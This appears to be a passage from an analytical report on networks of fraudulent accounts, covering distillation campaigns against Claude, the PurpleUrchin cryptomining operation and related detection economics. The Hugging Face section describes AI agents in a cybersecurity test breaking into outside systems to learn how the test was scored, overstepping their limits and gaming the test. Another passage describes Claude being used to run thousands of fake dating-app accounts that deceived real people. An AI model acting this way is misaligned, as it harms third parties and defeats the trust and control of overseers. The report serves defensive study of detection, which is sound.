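Anthropic also looked at the accounts' prompts. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. An honest customer might write that, but hundreds of coordinated accounts together sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

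Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, known as proxy services, which pass their customers' requests on to Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It replaced accounts that Anthropic banned and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes each account look more ordinary. Simple counts of requests per account also fail when the requests are spread across so many accounts. If a company sent 150,000 requests through 20,000 accounts, each account would make only seven or eight.

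Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts lasted. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Like the browser update at the telecom carrier, this coordinated switch is further evidence that the accounts belong together.

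### Larger campaigns in the following months

AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest known extraction attack on its models. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) gives the letter's totals as nearly 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

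Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. But if they count the same kind of activity, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after the period in the letter ended on June 5. Anthropic evidently knew about the campaign by late June.

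Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which were harder to link because they used residential IP addresses, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Alibaba's software also added the same instruction to each request, and this pattern was visible regardless of how the accounts paid.

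Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi. Linking the accounts could therefore identify the reseller that ran them, but Anthropic needed other evidence to tell which company had sent a given request.

The networks used their accounts at very different rates:

| Network | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
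| Alibaba, in the June letter | Nearly 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million | 10 days | About 1,100 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |

The averages assume that every account was open for the whole period, and Zhipu's assumes that its 273 accounts carried all its traffic. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have slowed Zhipu's traffic, and Alibaba's at its peak, but barely affected the others. It would also have blocked honest programmers, whose coding tools can send hundreds of requests a day.

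Moonshot's accounts would also have been hard to recognize from their prompts. Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's replies, so the prompts were presumably as varied as the customers. Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, which is some evidence that they were linked, but many honest customers live there too.

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization and act against them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require a suspicious customer to pass an identity check. Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning before it replies, so text copied through any account, even an undetected one, is less useful for training.

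Bans often didn't keep operators out for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to a research platform that served virologists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

Other AI companies also face distillation attacks. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to them since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on them in 2026, but Anthropic gives no account totals for either company.

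### PurpleUrchin and free cloud computing

PurpleUrchin is a closer match for the cloud provider, because its human operators were after computing power. They used software to open accounts on free trials and free plans, then used those accounts to mine cryptocurrency, which earns small amounts of money in exchange for computation.

*The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reported that researchers at the security company Sysdig had found more than 30 accounts at the software-hosting site GitHub, 2,000 at the cloud platform Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a service for building and testing software. Less than three months later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put the total at more than 130,000, including 100,723 at Heroku, in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. Unit 42 calls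 the group behind the campaign Automated Libra.

The second total is about 44 times the first. Some of the difference was real growth, since the operators opened GitHub accounts fastest in November 2022, after Morin's report. But Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019 and its use of Heroku to at least November 2021, so Sysdig had probably seen only a small part of the network.

At the November peak, the software created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. At that rate, it would have created all the accounts outside Heroku in four to seven days. So the peak was probably short, or Unit 42 missed many GitHub accounts. Unit 42 says its GitHub count is an estimate based on limited visibility.

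A velocity check would have slowed these sign-ups only if addresses were scarce. With the earlier limit of ten sign-ups an hour per address, the peak rate would have required 20 to 34 addresses. Morin reports that the operation used networks around the world, which made its accounts hard to link by address.

The early accounts' names were much easier to connect. Most of the GitHub usernames that Morin lists combine "web", "app" and "linux", often with long runs of eights. The operators later switched to random names, which removed this trace.

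Sysdig's software flagged a suspicious program on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing packaged software, and the investigation led to the accounts. Unit 42 analyzed more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's files and access logs. Neither team found the network by examining sign-ups, and the providers didn't have the files Unit 42 used when deciding whether to accept the accounts.

The files show how many accounts the operators created, but not how long each one lasted. Morin found that the operators created and used each GitHub repository, a folder for a software project, within one or two days. Some repositories disappeared, but Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub or the operators had deleted them. A weekly search for synchronized accounts, like Facebook's, might have found many of these repositories only after the operators had finished with them.

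### What PurpleUrchin earned and left unpaid

Morin estimates that a free account cost GitHub $15 a month in computing and cost the other providers $7 to $10. If all 130,000 accounts had used one month's free allowance, which nobody has established, the providers would have lost about $0.9 million to $2 million.

The operators earned very little by comparison. Morin calculates that they would need about $103,000 of GitHub's computing to earn $137. At $15 of computing per account, that would take about 6,900 accounts for a month, each earning two cents.

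A phone check could therefore have made the free accounts unprofitable. Even the Russian average in the Cambridge price index, 8 cents per verification, is four times what an account would have earned. If three accounts shared each number, the cost would still be 2.7 cents per account. The case shows that a small cost can matter a lot when each account earns little, although these are 2025 prices and the operators might have switched to something more profitable than mining.

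Payment checks weren't enough to prevent losses. Unit 42 concludes some accounts used false or possibly stolen card details, ran up bills and never paid. One of the largest unpaid balances it found was $190, nearly 13 times Morin's estimate for a month of free GitHub use. Unit 42 suspects other balances were much larger.

A one-dollar authorization like AWS's doesn't show that the customer owns the card or that the bank will approve a bill at the end of the month. A provider can limit its losses by keeping a new customer's spending low until the first payment clears.

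### Many agents and few accounts at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to try to learn how the test scored their answers. METR found roughly 1,200 agents communicating on a message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion needed very few accounts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they broke into four accounts at four outside services. OpenAI adds in its later technical report that an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed online. Some agents also tried to create accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had observed no successful attempt. The intrusion therefore tests how well defenders notice many agents working in parallel, but it provides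 little evidence about identity or payment checks.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini. The agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code and some internal data.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, after they had moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests a faster human response would have helped.

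OpenAI's own monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 5 about earlier agents misusing the same type of internal service. On-call staff traced the first alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. After the second, OpenAI took the affected service offline but resumed testing on July 7. It noticed suspicious activity again on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended.

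OpenAI could easily link the agents to one operator because it was running them. It had more difficulty recognizing that their communication was dangerous. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't know how significant the agents' message board was.

The agents' behavior was highly synchronized. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. But these agents were exchanging messages, so their behavior doesn't show that isolated copies would have acted together. Many also stopped at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR doesn't know, so some of the fall in activity came before Hugging Face cut them off.

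### How much a delay costs

The cases differ greatly in how long the operator was active and what it gained:

| Case | Accounts | Gain | Known period of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese AI companies | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges | Not published |
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| PurpleUrchin | Over 130,000 | Free and unpaid computing | More than three years |
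| Hugging Face intrusion | 4 at outside services, plus 14 exposed user logins | Private code and internal data | About two and a half days |

A short delay in detection can do more harm than a long one. PurpleUrchin operated for years but may have earned only a few cents from many of its accounts. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have gained about 21 million exchanges from a single week's delay, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

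Closing the accounts also helps more in some cases than others. When a cloud provider closes a mining account, the mining stops. But a company that has already copied Claude's answers can keep training on them after Anthropic bans its accounts, and Hugging Face can't undo the exposure of private code that someone has already read.

Replacement makes speed more important. The group-exposure model assumed that an operator doesn't replace closed accounts, but Anthropic's cases show that some do. If an operator opens a steady number of accounts each day, the number open at any time is

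open accounts = new accounts per day × average lifetime in days

To keep 20,000 accounts open, an operator needs about 667 new ones a day if each lasts 30 days, and 6,667 a day if each lasts three. At the American average of $0.26 per phone verification, verification costs rise from about $173 to $1,733 a day. Faster detection therefore raises the operator's costs even if it never shuts the network down, and it creates more sign-ups for velocity checks to count.

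An operator can avoid some of this by holding a second pool of accounts in reserve, as Alibaba seems to have done. To end such a campaign, the provider has to find the reserve before it bans the first pool, or recognize the same traffic when it moves. But while the provider looks for the reserve, the accounts it is watching keep working. At 3 million exchanges a day, one extra day of watching would have given Alibaba almost as many exchanges as Moonshot collected in the whole campaign described in February.

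### Networks that nobody has found

All these cases come from networks that somebody discovered, so they are a poor guide to networks in general. Suppose 100 networks exist and half of them share payment cards. If providers find 80% of the networks that share cards and 10% of the rest, they will discover 45 networks, 40 of which share cards. Anyone who studied only those 45 would conclude that 89% of networks share cards, although the true figure is 50%.

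Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic and repeated prompts may appear so often in disclosures because those are the traces providers know how to find. A careful network with a few dozen accounts and ordinary-looking requests might never appear in any company's figures.

Companies also choose which discoveries to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are among the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous six months. The increase could mean more abuse, better detection or stricter enforcement. The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure would be about 0.2% of the 11.4 million.

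Some of those bans were mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months and overturned 42,000 bans, more than the total number of accounts in the February networks. Some wrongly banned customers probably never appealed, so the number of mistaken bans could be higher. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the overturned bans came from linking accounts.

The companies that publish these figures also have their own interests. According to TechInformed, Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have published its February findings to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips. Anthropic does argue in its announcement that the attacks strengthen the case for export controls. The account totals may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's logs. Sysdig and Palo Alto Networks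 sell products that detect the kind of abuse they describe.

Sometimes the evidence comes from outside the affected services, as when police seized SIMCARTEL's hardware. This evidence can reveal accounts the services missed, but it overrepresents operations with equipment that someone can seize or files that someone can read.

### What human-run networks can say about agents

People directed the Anthropic networks and PurpleUrchin, so these cases are only indirect evidence about autonomous agents. The operators chose the targets, paid for the accounts and decided what to do after a ban. An agent would have to do all this itself or get a person to help.

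PurpleUrchin's sign-up software resembles a group of agent copies in that nearly the same program created each account. It created more than 130,000 accounts, which suggests that similarity alone is not enough to expose a group. However, nobody has published how many of those accounts the providers had already linked or closed.

A fixed program can fail when a provider changes a form, while an agent may be able to read the new form and continue. That could make agents harder to stop than PurpleUrchin. But agents have habits in what they write and choose that a simple script doesn't have, and these give the provider more to compare.

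In another case from Anthropic's September disclosure, a Chinese app studio used Claude to directly run more than 4,700 fake accounts on its dating apps. At least 25,000 real people talked to these accounts over two weeks in April 2026. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation. But the studio owned the apps, so the accounts never had to pass another company's sign-up checks.

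The Hugging Face agents acted much more independently, but they mostly relied on other people's accounts. None of these cases shows what would happen if a thousand autonomous agents each tried to open and keep an account with a provider that was comparing them.
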